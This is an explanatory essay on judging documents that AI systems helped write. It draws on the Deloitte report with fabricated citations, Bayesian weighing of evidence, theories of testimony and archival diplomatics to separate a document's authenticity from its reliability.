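# What reviewers need to know about AI involvement in a document

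## Judging a document that an AI system helped to make

The provenance of a document is the history of who or what made it, from what and by which steps, and who has held or changed it since. AI involvement is any part an AI system had in that history, whether it chose the evidence, drafted the text or only corrected the spelling. A reviewer is anyone who must decide whether to rely on a document, such as a regulator, judge, editor, auditor or manager. A reviewer learns little from the bare statement that a document was "made with AI", because it applies both to a report in which a chatbot only corrected the punctuation and to one in which a chatbot made up the evidence.

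Reviewers often face this problem because AI systems now draft a large share of professional text. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, noted that one agreement would give more than 470,000 staff at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, access to Anthropic's Claude. Since August 2026, European Union law has also imposed duties to mark AI-generated content, so reviewers will have more labels to interpret.

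### The Deloitte report of 2025

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that suspend the payments of welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages. The department states on the report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), that it has begun immediate steps on the actions Deloitte marked as urgent. In a press release, *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) used the findings to argue for scrapping the framework.

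Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that something was wrong with a Deloitte report when it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspect references. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of letters and emails disclosed under freedom-of-information law. Two books attributed to Crawford did not exist, and Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, though the citation gave volume, issue and page numbers in a real law journal. An article by Terry Carney did exist, but under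 another title. Deloitte had cited it to support advice on modular software design, but by the journalist's account it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. The client had agreed to one use of AI, which was to help analyse the code with a set of ChatGPT-based tools running in the department's own cloud account. After the analysis, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" citations, tasks the letter calls "publishing related". For the citations, staff pasted in the full source list and the drafts and asked for finished versions in the house style. People reviewed the output and corrected some of the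 mistakes but missed others.

In the same letter, Deloitte claimed that the employment department already knew the cause. The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied on 8 September that nobody had told the department that generative AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte withdrew the claim four days later. CFO Dive later confirmed the refund. On 14 October the firm's chief executive wrote, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had described a review that followed its training and policies. Both accounts may be true if somebody reviewed the output less thoroughly than the policy required, but an outsider can't tell.

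Deloitte sent the department a corrected report on 26 September that disclosed the use of AI but, as HCAMag points out, named only the approved tools for code analysis. The disclosure was accurate but incomplete. A careful reader relying on it would have checked the wrong pages, because the known errors were in the footnotes and the case summary, where staff had used the tools that Deloitte left out. The department replaced the report again, with further corrections, in February 2026.

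A second Australian case gives some idea of what fuller disclosure would have achieved. Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities, and the firm stated in the report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still cited sources that do not exist, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). The government ordered a revision after people whom Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) calls "internet sleuths" found errors. Guardian Australia then found that the appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they add up to A$659 million. Deloitte had not listed addition among the tasks it used AI for, and Stanciuc does not attribute the wrong total to AI, so a person may well have made that mistake. The disclosure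 gave readers a reason to check the references but not the sums, and it did not show that anybody at Deloitte had checked either.

Similar cases have come up elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a health-care report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases that had embarrassed governments, and Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, reported that even the world's largest accounting firms had not brought invented information under control. These cases can't give an error rate, because nobody counts the AI-assisted reports that turned out to be sound. They do show that a report can contain false references even when a large firm wrote it, a client paid for it and people reviewed it.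 Outsiders caught the errors in both Australian cases.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token it knows, then picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. They first adjust them to improve its predictions of the next token across an enormous quantity of writing, then to make it give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

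Suppose an unfinished footnote opens with Crawford's name. She did write *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, published in 2017, as well as blog posts with titles close to those of the invented books. A likely continuation is therefore a title that begins "The Rule of Law and", followed by the name of a law publisher, a recent year and a short run of page numbers. Each step is a reasonable guess, but the result is a reference to a book that nobody wrote. Deloitte has not published the exchange between its staff and the tool, so this is only an illustration of how such errors arise. It does explain why invented references tend to look plausible, since they attach a real scholar to a topic near her own.

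This procedure doesn't require the model to look anything up. Developers have since connected models to search engines, document stores and programs that run calculations, and a model that is given the source has much less to guess. It can still make errors, though. Deloitte's staff had pasted in their complete source list and got false citations back. The models behind MyAssist, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, and the systems on sale in late 2026 are far stronger. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often current models make errors, but better evidence of how little a reader can tell from the page.

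Before language models, twenty orderly pages on a technical subject usually meant that the writer understood most of it. Writers who had not done the reading tended to misuse terms, skip steps or cite sources vaguely, while a footnote with exact page numbers suggested that someone had opened the book. These were only rough signs, since fluent people could bluff and many sound reports are badly written. They worked because such prose was hard to produce without doing the work, which is no longer true. A language model can write a clear paragraph about a test that nobody ran. A reviewer who wants evidence of the work now has to get it from the underlying records or from a trustworthy provenance record. A provenance record is any statement of a document's history, such as a written disclosure, a log, signed metadata in the file, or a watermark in the wording.

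### Genuine documents and correct ones

Whether a document is genuine and whether it is accurate are separate questions. Archivists make a related distinction between authenticity and reliability. The Deloitte report was genuine, since the firm named on the cover wrote and delivered it, and the department published it on its own website. It would have passed a test for forgery or tampering, even though the book it cited on the rule of law does not exist. An unsigned photocopy of unknown origin, on the other hand, can be accurate in every line. The distinction matters for AI because much of the technology for recording provenance helps establish whether a document is genuine, while most of the worry about language models is about accuracy.

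A false reference does not make the conclusion it is cited for false. Deloitte said in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the companion to the main report, that its corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. That is believable for findings that came from comparing computer code with legislation, because they did not depend on a book by Crawford. Rudge questioned the basis for the rest. He observed that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, and took this as a sign that the original claims were not based on any particular source. If he is right, the firm made its claims first and looked for support afterwards, and correcting the footnotes does not fix that. Rishniw noted Deloitte's assurance about the findings but warned that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis.

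### Four kinds of fact about AI involvement

A reviewer might want to know which AI tool helped make the document, at what stage, how much it contributed, and what checking people did.

Reviewers need to know which AI tool was used, which version, and what it could access. The Australian department cared about this mainly for security reasons, and approved a system inside its own cloud account. For accuracy, it matters more whether the model had access to the sources and data or wrote from its training alone.

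The stage of AI involvement is the point in the work at which the AI system was used: choosing evidence, analysing it, drafting, or editing. The name of a stage can fail to show that the system was asked for new facts. The known errors in the Deloitte report came from work on citations, which would naturally seem less risky than analysis of the code. But the task included completing citations. Unlike formatting, this means adding information, and a model asked to add a missing title or page number will usually supply something.

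Extent is how much of the document the AI system produced. In the 237-page Deloitte report, only a number of references and one case summary were known to be faulty. The firm could fairly say that these faults left most of the report unaffected. But the false references were scattered through the text, and a reader who found one could not tell where the others were.

Human checking covers who examined the substance of the document, what they checked it against, and how thoroughly. Deloitte's staff did review the output. A person can truthfully report having reviewed the citations whether they read them only for consistent style or searched a library catalogue for each title. Only the search would show whether the books exist, and it would do so within minutes.

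### A test report with 100 claims

In this invented example, a company has built a battery pack and wants permission to sell it. Its engineers run the tests themselves and keep the measurements. An engineer gives the results to a language model, which drafts a 20-page test report containing 100 factual claims: temperatures and voltages, descriptions of how the team ran each test, comparisons with published standards, and references to earlier work. The company sends the report to a review board, which was not present at the tests and has time to trace only ten of the claims back to their source.

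Suppose that five of the claims are wrong. If the board checks ten at random, it has about a 58 per cent chance of missing all five, so a clean result would be weak reassurance. Now suppose the model had the engineers' measurements for 80 of the claims but no data for the other 20, and that all five errors are among those 20. If the board knew which claims lacked data, it could use its ten checks on them, and its chance of missing every error would fall to under 2 per cent. The board would be checking the same number of claims in the same report, but with knowledge of how the company made it. If the company's disclosure pointed the board to the other 80 claims instead, the ten checks would find no errors, and the board would approve a report with five.

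## When the origin of a document should change what a reader believes

In the battery example, ten checks were far more useful to the board once it knew which claims the model had written without data. Readers can use probability theory to work out how much a fact like that should change what they believe.

### The weight of a statement

The weight of a document is how far it should move a reviewer's belief in its contents. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, surveyed a measure of weight that he and Alan Turing had used in codebreaking during the Second World War. It depends on two numbers: the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, and its probability if the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which Good calls the Bayes factor. A reader multiplies the odds by it:

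odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1.

For a reviewer, the evidence is that a document contains a particular statement, and the hypothesis is that the statement is true. Suppose the battery report states that the pack passed a vibration test. If the model drafted that sentence from the engineers' records, it might write "passed" 98 times in 100 when the pack had passed and 2 times in 100 when it had failed. The likelihood ratio is then 49, and a board that started with even odds should now be 98 per cent sure that the pack passed. But if nobody gave the model any record of the test, it might write the same sentence 95 times in 100 whether the pack had passed or failed, because most reports of this kind contain one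 like it. The ratio is then 1, and the statement should not change what the board believes.

The starting odds matter too. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that someone who hears of a dead man returning to life should ask whether it is more probable that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken. The same reasoning applies to ordinary claims. If only one pack in ten of this design passes the vibration test, the board starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 49 makes it about 84 per cent sure, instead of the 98 per cent it would reach from even odds.

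Good prefers to take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because the weights of independent pieces of evidence can then be added. Turing's unit for this logarithm, the deciban, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4. Good describes it as roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive, which makes it a useful unit for weighing facts about AI involvement.

### Calibrated trust

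In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls forecasters well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time in the long run. A reviewer's trust in documents can meet the same standard. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of a large number of claims, about 95 per cent of them should turn out to be right.

Calibrated trust can be high or low. A reviewer who gives every reading from a good thermometer a 50 per cent chance of being right is cautious but badly calibrated. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* starts from the problem that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately, and notes that trust guides them when a system is too complex to understand completely. A disclosure does harm if it makes readers more suspicious of a sound document or reassures them about one full of errors.

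Besides being calibrated, a reviewer needs to know which claims are most likely to be wrong. Five of the 100 claims in the battery report were wrong, so a board that was 95 per cent confident of every claim would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't know which ones to check. If it knew which 20 claims lacked data, and how such claims usually turn out, it could be nearly certain of the other 80 and only 75 per cent confident of those 20. That would also be calibrated, and much more useful because the board could check those 20 first.

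Adjusting trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances takes effort. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people ideally do this, but often settle for a general impression of the speaker. In one experiment they describe, people judged the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs, and judgments made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. A bare "made with AI" label gives a reader little more than a general impression to judge by.

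### Facts that change what a reviewer does

Good points out that what someone should do depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose the board needs 10 minutes to check a claim and always finds the error if there is one, and each error it misses adds 200 minutes of later work. Skipping a check saves 10 minutes but adds, on average, 200 minutes times the chance of an error, so checking saves time on average whenever that chance is above 5 per cent.

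| Chance that the claim is wrong | Average loss without a check | Cost of a check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 4.0 minutes | 10 minutes | Skip the check |
| 2.1% | 4.2 minutes | 10 minutes | Skip the check |
| 5.0% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | No difference |
| 10.0% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Check |

Models differ in their error rates. Suppose the board has assumed that the drafting tool gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, and then learns that the true figure is 10 per cent. Checking all 100 claims would take 1,000 minutes and avoid an average loss of 2,000 minutes. The board should switch from checking nothing to checking everything, so learning the true rate saves it an average of 1,000 minutes.

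Suppose the board instead learns that the tool also corrected the grammar. Corrections occasionally change the meaning, so the chance of an error rises from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. The average loss goes up by 12 seconds a claim, and the board still checks nothing. This fact weighs about a fifth of a deciban, and the board would need around nineteen independent facts of that weight before checking became worthwhile.

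A fact about a document's origin is useful if it changes the chance of error enough to change what the reviewer does. The same fact can be useful to one reviewer and useless to another. If a missed error could cause a fire, and the board treats that as equivalent to 10,000 lost minutes, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. The board should then check every claim whether the tool's error rate is 2 or 10 per cent. If a check takes an hour and a missed error still wastes 200 minutes, the threshold rises to 30 per cent and the board should check nothing at either rate. A less thorough check also raises the threshold. If a check takes 10 minutes but finds only half the errors, it is worth doing only when the error rate is above 10 per cent.

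If the board has time for only ten checks, it might still send the report back to the company because of a high overall error rate, but that rate would not help it choose which claims to trace.

### What a check makes irrelevant

Once the board has compared a claim with its source, the origin of the wording hardly matters. This is called screening off, which means that knowing one fact makes another irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, when running, gives a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 per cent. But if they already know the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks expertise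 works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments persuade experts. A reader who fully understands the argument has little left to learn from the expert's reputation.

If the battery report gives a peak temperature of 61 degrees and the board finds the same figure in the sensor log, it no longer matters whether an engineer or a model typed the number. The board may still want to know how the log was produced, including whether somebody attached the sensor to the right cell. Formal mathematical proofs are a clearer case, because a program called a proof checker can test whether every step follows by the rules of logic. A proof that passes is as good from a language model as from a professor, provided that the formal statement means what its readers take it to mean.

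Yudkowsky recognises limits to this. The reader has to be able to follow the argument. A good authority is also more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and a reader can't make up for that by examining the evidence on the page.

Omissions are a serious problem in a test report. Suppose a sound battery pack passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a faulty one passes half the time. If the engineers pick five runs at random and report that the pack passed all five, the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound pack is about 30. Suppose instead they ran the test 12 times and told the model to present the five best results. A faulty pack would pass at least five of the 12 runs about 81 per cent of the time, so five reported passes now give a ratio of only about 1.2, or roughly one deciban. In both cases all five statements are true and match the log, so the board could not tell the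 difference by checking them. It would have to ask how many runs there were and who or what chose the ones to report.

A check also makes origin irrelevant only for the claim that the board checked. For the rest, the board has to rely on what it knows about how the company made the report, including what it has learned from the checks. Suppose it thinks the tool is equally likely to have an error rate of 2 or 10 per cent. The chance that any one claim is wrong is then 6 per cent, just above the threshold. The board checks ten claims at random and finds no errors, a result that is 2.3 times as probable at the lower rate. The chance of an error in each remaining claim falls to 4.4 per cent, and the board can reasonably stop. The checks have taken 100 minutes, and the board still knows less than it would if it had an accurate error rate for the tool. The calculation also assumes that errors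 are scattered at random. If they are bunched together, as they were among the 20 claims without data, ten clean checks are less reassuring.

### The genetic-fallacy objection

Logic teachers warn their students against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Someone could use that warning to argue that reviewers should ignore AI involvement altogether:

1. Whether a statement is true depends only on its content. "The cell reached 61 degrees" is true if the cell reached 61 degrees.
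2. The history of the statement, including any part that AI played in it, is not part of its content.
3. A reader who wants to know whether a statement is true should consider only what makes it true or false.
4. The reader should therefore ignore whether AI helped to write it.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, allows that content usually settles truth, apart from odd cases such as beliefs about their own causes. The mistake is in the third step, because something can be evidence for a fact without making it true. A thermometer reading is a good reason to think a room is warm, even though it does not make the room warm. Klement's example is a person with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight. People are almost always right about such things, so how the person came to believe it is a good reason to think the cat is there.

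It is harder to use a statement's origin to show that it is false. Klement points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Someone who learns that an answer came from the toy loses a reason to believe it but gains no reason to believe the opposite. The likelihood ratio is 1, and only a ratio below 1 would count against the answer. A reviewer who concludes that a claim is false simply because AI wrote it commits the genetic fallacy, but it is reasonable to conclude that the claim still needs support.

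A journal reference that a model has guessed, complete with volume, issue and page numbers, is almost certainly false, because only a tiny share of possible references are real and guessing doesn't improve those odds. The guess is not evidence against the reference, so very specific claims are not an exception, though they can look like one. Klement mentions the similar case of an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions.

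The objection is right about arguments. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, where the source matters, from argument, where it does not, since a liar can still reason correctly. Most test reports contain both. A reader who was not in the laboratory has to take somebody's word that a sensor showed 61 degrees. But anyone can add up two costs in an appendix, as Guardian Australia did with the study of the three universities, so it makes no difference who or what did the sum first.

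### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers have long disagreed about when a person may believe testimony. Hume held that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. His view's modern version is called reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require the listener to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Some ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth, while others ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, partly because the same person may be reliable about music but not politics.

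Anti-reductionists think people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Sperber and colleagues trace the view to Thomas Reid, who argued in 1764 that God had given humans a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of the cases that are awkward for each side. Three-year-olds have had no chance to test their parents' reliability, yet surely they can learn from them. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer. These cases count against reductionism, which requires positive reasons to trust a source. Critics of the opposing view, that we may believe what we are told unless we have reason to doubt it, imagine a notebook dropped by aliens, with sentences in what looks like English about tigers eating their friends.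 The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but it would be foolish to believe it. The notebook is the closest case to a page of text from an unknown AI system, because the reader has no idea what process produced the words.

A reviewer who knows how a document was produced can often leave this dispute unresolved. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may have good reason to believe him at first, but not after opening their eyes and seeing that he is wearing a blindfold. Reductionists and anti-reductionists can agree about that, but they would disagree about a report that doesn't say whether AI was used. A reductionist board would need some reason to trust the report before relying on it, while an anti-reductionist board could rely on it until a reason for doubt came up. The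 reductionists seem to have the better case here, since Reid's argument depends on a human disposition to tell the truth. That disposition does not obviously cover sentences composed by a program, unless a person has checked them and stands behind them.

Sperber and colleagues argue that trust depends on constant, mostly unconscious vigilance, and that a reliable source must both be competent and intend to share what it knows. AI involvement bears mainly on competence. The intentions in the battery case are those of the company, which wants to sell the pack. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader of those reports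 would have had good reason to ask who paid for them, which a disclosure about AI would not have revealed.

Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He warns that a quick and smooth performance in a debate may only show polish. Fluent AI prose presents the same difficulty. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can often check later whether a prediction that only an expert could have made came true. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse years ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens that day. A review board could likewise track how many claims in a company's past reports turned out to be right.

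Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is as likely to agree with the first one's false beliefs as with the true ones. Suppose the battery company asks another AI model to review the draft. If that model approves 80 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. If it approves 95 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones, the ratio is about 2.4. Its approval would then reduce a claim's chance of being wrong from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, which is low enough for the board to skip the check. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is sometimes false, and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. The battery calculation does not need the general principle, because it starts from the two approval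 rates. If the company states only that a second model approved the report, the board does not know either rate.

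## Diplomatics and the difference between authentic and reliable

A board that has no error rates for a company or its tools can still examine the document and ask how the company produced it. Diplomatics is the study of written records in this way. Its name comes from the Greek *diploma*, something folded, which came to mean a formal deed issued by a ruler. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted the discipline to modern records. Her *Diplomatics* (1989) defines it as the study of how documents arise, what form they take, how people pass them on, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts they describe.

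### From forged charters to a method

Duranti explains that in the ancient world, a document counted as authentic because it was kept in a temple, public office or archive. People took advantage of this by depositing forgeries there. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's law code introduced rules for spotting forgeries, but the rules covered only documents of that time.

Renaissance scholars used history and language to test older documents. In the Donation of Constantine, the fourth-century emperor appeared to grant the pope power over the western empire. Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 that it was a forgery. One of his arguments was that the text lists "satraps", a Persian title for governors, among Constantine's officials, which no Roman decree of the period would have done.

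In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Van Papenbroeck published rules for judging old parchments. He used them to reject a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, which cast doubt on all the charters of his dynasty. Most of these belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had worked there, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, the founding work of diplomatics. He sorted about 200 documents into groups and compared their material, ink, language, script, punctuation, standard phrases, signatures and seals.

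Nineteenth-century scholars turned to studying how documents were produced. Julius Ficker noticed that the dates on some documents did not fit their places of issue, and concluded that an act and the writing of its record could happen at different times. A test report has the same gap between the day the engineers ran the test and the day a person or program wrote it up.

Valla's kind of test catches a writer who does not know the conventions, so it is much less useful against a language model. The later interest in how documents are produced is more helpful to a reviewer of AI-assisted work.

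### Reliability, authenticity, integrity and accuracy

Duranti uses "record" to mean a document that somebody makes or receives in the course of an activity. A record's reliability is its capacity to stand for the facts it is about. An official who sees a reliable certificate of citizenship can treat the holder as a citizen without investigating further. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti writes that reliability depends only on the completeness of the record's form and the degree of control over the procedure of its creation.

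Form covers the features of a record that do not depend on its subject. The two most commonly required are a date, which shows the writer's relation to the events, and a signature, which makes somebody responsible for the content. The procedure of creation includes rules about who may sign, who else must record the same fact, who handles the record on its way, and where the office files it. Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office, but e-mails the other directly, with no copy to the files and no request for a receipt. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the first and should verify the second.

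A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be. Authenticity depends on what happens after the record is complete, as people send, store and copy it. InterPARES, an international research project directed by Duranti that studies trustworthy digital records, divides authenticity into identity and integrity. *Authenticity and Authentication* (Duranti, 2021) lists the attributes that make up identity: the persons who took part in making the record, its dates, the matter it concerns, its links to other records, and any attachments.

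Integrity is the quality of being complete and unaltered in all essential respects. Archivists were never strict about this with parchment, and would accept a few holes if they could still read the text. Integrity is harder to judge in digital files, because changing a single bit can change a number on the screen, while converting a file to a newer format changes many bits but may leave every word as it was.

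*Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022), an InterPARES paper, calls a record accurate if its data are unchanged and unchangeable. This is close to integrity, and narrower than the everyday meaning of accuracy, that the statements are correct. A temperature can pass unchanged through ten versions of a report and still be wrong because the engineer misread the sensor.

Duranti insists that proving a record authentic does not make it more reliable than it was when somebody made it. In the battery report, for example, the statement that the pack passed its vibration test had a likelihood ratio of 49 if the model drafted it from the engineers' records. A 10 per cent chance that somebody has since swapped the page for one that reports a pass regardless of the result lowers the ratio to about 8. Proof that nobody altered the report restores it to 49. But if the model had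 no record of the test, the ratio was 1 from the start and stays there however well the company protects the file.

Duranti's example is an e-mail written without any set form or procedure. An electronic seal or time stamp can make it an authentic record, but not a reliable one. She complained in 1995 that organisations were putting their effort into seals and time stamps while their staff produced "the sloppiest records creation ever". In a framework quoted by InterPARES Trust, a later phase of the project, Duranti, Suderman and Todd hold that only the person or organisation that makes a record is responsible for its reliability. An archive or software supplier that receives the file afterwards can't make it reliable.

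### Authentic and false, forged and true

Authenticity and truth can come apart in both directions:

| | What it states is true | What it states is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | The company's battery report, unaltered, giving the correct peak temperature | A properly issued birth certificate with the wrong date of birth |
| **Not authentic** | A charter forged to replace one lost in a fire, stating rights the owner really had | The Donation of Constantine |

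Duranti gives the example of forged medieval charters. Landowners who lost their documents to fire or war could lose their rights, because they had no other proof, so some wrote new charters with the same content and counterfeited the signature and seal. A historian could learn the truth about the land from such a charter, although the king never issued it. In 1989 Duranti treated the truth of the content as a separate, "historical" kind of authenticity, but in her later work she uses "authenticity" only for identity and integrity.

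Reliability does not appear in the grid because it concerns how a record was made. A registry office that records one birthday incorrectly may still be reliable if its procedure nearly always produces correct certificates.

### Drafts, originals and copies

A draft is a provisional text meant to be corrected. An original is the first complete version that can have an effect, such as starting an application. A copy reproduces an original. Duranti argues that none of these labels is enough to determine how reliable a record is. Originals are usually more reliable than copies because they are complete and the office controls their creation most closely. But when Roman towns transcribed private agreements into public registers, the official procedure could make the copy more reliable than the original. Some official drafts that have gone through several rounds of dated and initialled approvals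 are as reliable as the final version.

The battery report is a draft when the model produces it, and becomes an original when the company signs it and sends it to the board. Drafts have traditionally had gaps and rough passages where the writer had more to do. A model can supply the headings, the date, a reference for every claim and a space for the signature in its first draft. Deloitte's footnote to an invented journal article was complete in form. Completeness of form, one of Duranti's two grounds for reliability, has therefore lost much of its value as evidence, and reviewers have to rely more on the other, control over the procedure.

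Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, argues that digital systems hold no originals, because a computer stores the parts of a record separately and assembles a new copy each time somebody opens it. She also points out that a PDF copies what is visible but not the metadata. The board could therefore receive a faithful copy of all 20 pages without any information about how the company made them.

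### The persons of a record

In diplomatics, every document needs an author, a writer and an addressee, though one person can fill more than one role. InterPARES adds an originator and a creator for digital records. In the battery example, suppose an engineer prompts the model and the company's head of testing signs the result.

| Role | Meaning | In the battery report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person or body with authority to issue the record, or in whose name somebody issues it | The company |
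| Writer | The person responsible for the wording | The head of testing, if she has taken charge of the wording |
| Addressee | The person or body the record is meant for | The review board |
| Originator | The person whose digital account produced the record | The engineer |
| Creator | The person or body whose archive holds the record | The company, and the board for the copy it keeps |

In diplomatics, the author of a document need not compose any of it. The third article in Duranti's *Diplomatics* series analyses letters patent, a formal royal document, issued in Lower Canada in the name of George III. The king was the author, and Alured Clarke, his lieutenant-governor, was the writer. A secretary who only compiles a text is not its writer in this sense, because they have no authority over the wording. An AI model is in a similar position, however much of the text it composes.

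By 1990 some archivists had suggested that the designers of computer systems were partly authors of the records, because they had built knowledge into the systems. Duranti strongly disagreed. She argued that a spreadsheet that calculates the tax on a sale does what an accountant would do under an established office procedure. Similarly, if she writes a letter using the word processor WordPerfect, "the author of the letter is not WordPerfect".

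Her conclusion applies to language models more easily than her reasoning does. An author needs the authority to issue a document, and a model has none. But she reasoned that computer systems only embody choices people have made. A spreadsheet applies a rule somebody could have written down beforehand, while a language model composes sentences that neither its developer nor its user chose. The company is still the author of the battery report, but the report may have no writer unless a person goes through the wording and adopts it.

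Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, accepts that AI systems strain the traditional view of computers as tools, but concludes that they are not authors under existing frameworks and would not be unless legislation recognised them as legal persons. Even then, she asks who would be liable for their actions. For some documents, it is hard to find any responsible person. *Synthetic documents in the archives of the future* (2026), from the Budapest university ELTE, contrasts machine-generated papers and legal opinions, which at least have a "quasi-author", with online material that nobody can connect to a person.

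Archivists regard a record as authentic with respect to its creator if the creator relied on it in ordinary business, even if the record is a forgery. If a rival forged the battery report and the board relied on it to approve the pack, the copy in the board's files would be an authentic record of what the board relied on, but not an authentic report by the company. A reviewer who hears that a document is authentic should therefore ask what it is an authentic record of.

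### A signature on an unread report

The head of testing might sign the report without opening it. Duranti discusses a similar case involving Charles II, who answered a mocking epitaph by Lord Rochester by saying that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. Duranti replies that the king was the author of everything done in his name and by his command. Historians have found that he did not know about many of those acts and opposed others, but this did not change their legal effect.

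By the same reasoning, the company is the author of the unread report, the report is authentic, and the company has to answer for it. But the signature is almost no evidence that the claims are right. Someone who signs without reading would sign a report with five errors as readily as one with none, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Requiring a signature could still help if fear of blame makes the engineers more careful beforehand.

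Who the writer is depends on what happened before the signature. If the engineer had authority over the wording and went through the draft line by line, the engineer is the writer. The head of testing is then more like a countersigner, an official who vouches that the office followed its procedure and that the form is complete, but not that the content is right. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the board understands what the signature means. If nobody read the draft, nobody acted as its writer, even though the report names one.

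Duranti distinguishes competence, the authority and capacity to perform an act, from responsibility, the obligation to answer for it. The head of testing accepted responsibility and had the authority to sign, but did not use her capacity to judge the report. The board could not tell this from the pages, which would look the same if she had spent a week reviewing them.

### Paradata

Paradata is documentation of the tools, procedures and people that produced a piece of information. The word comes from survey research, where the sociologist Mick Couper saw in the late 1990s that a computer running a questionnaire could record keystrokes and cursor movements as well as answers, and that these could help researchers judge the questionnaire itself. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, apply the idea to archives that use AI. Metadata, in the narrow sense, describes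 a record so that people can find, display and analyse it, while paradata describes how the record came to be as it is. Cameron and colleagues report one critic's view that this is a distinction without a difference, and they accept that the same item can count as either, depending on the question. Even the critic wants people to document the process.

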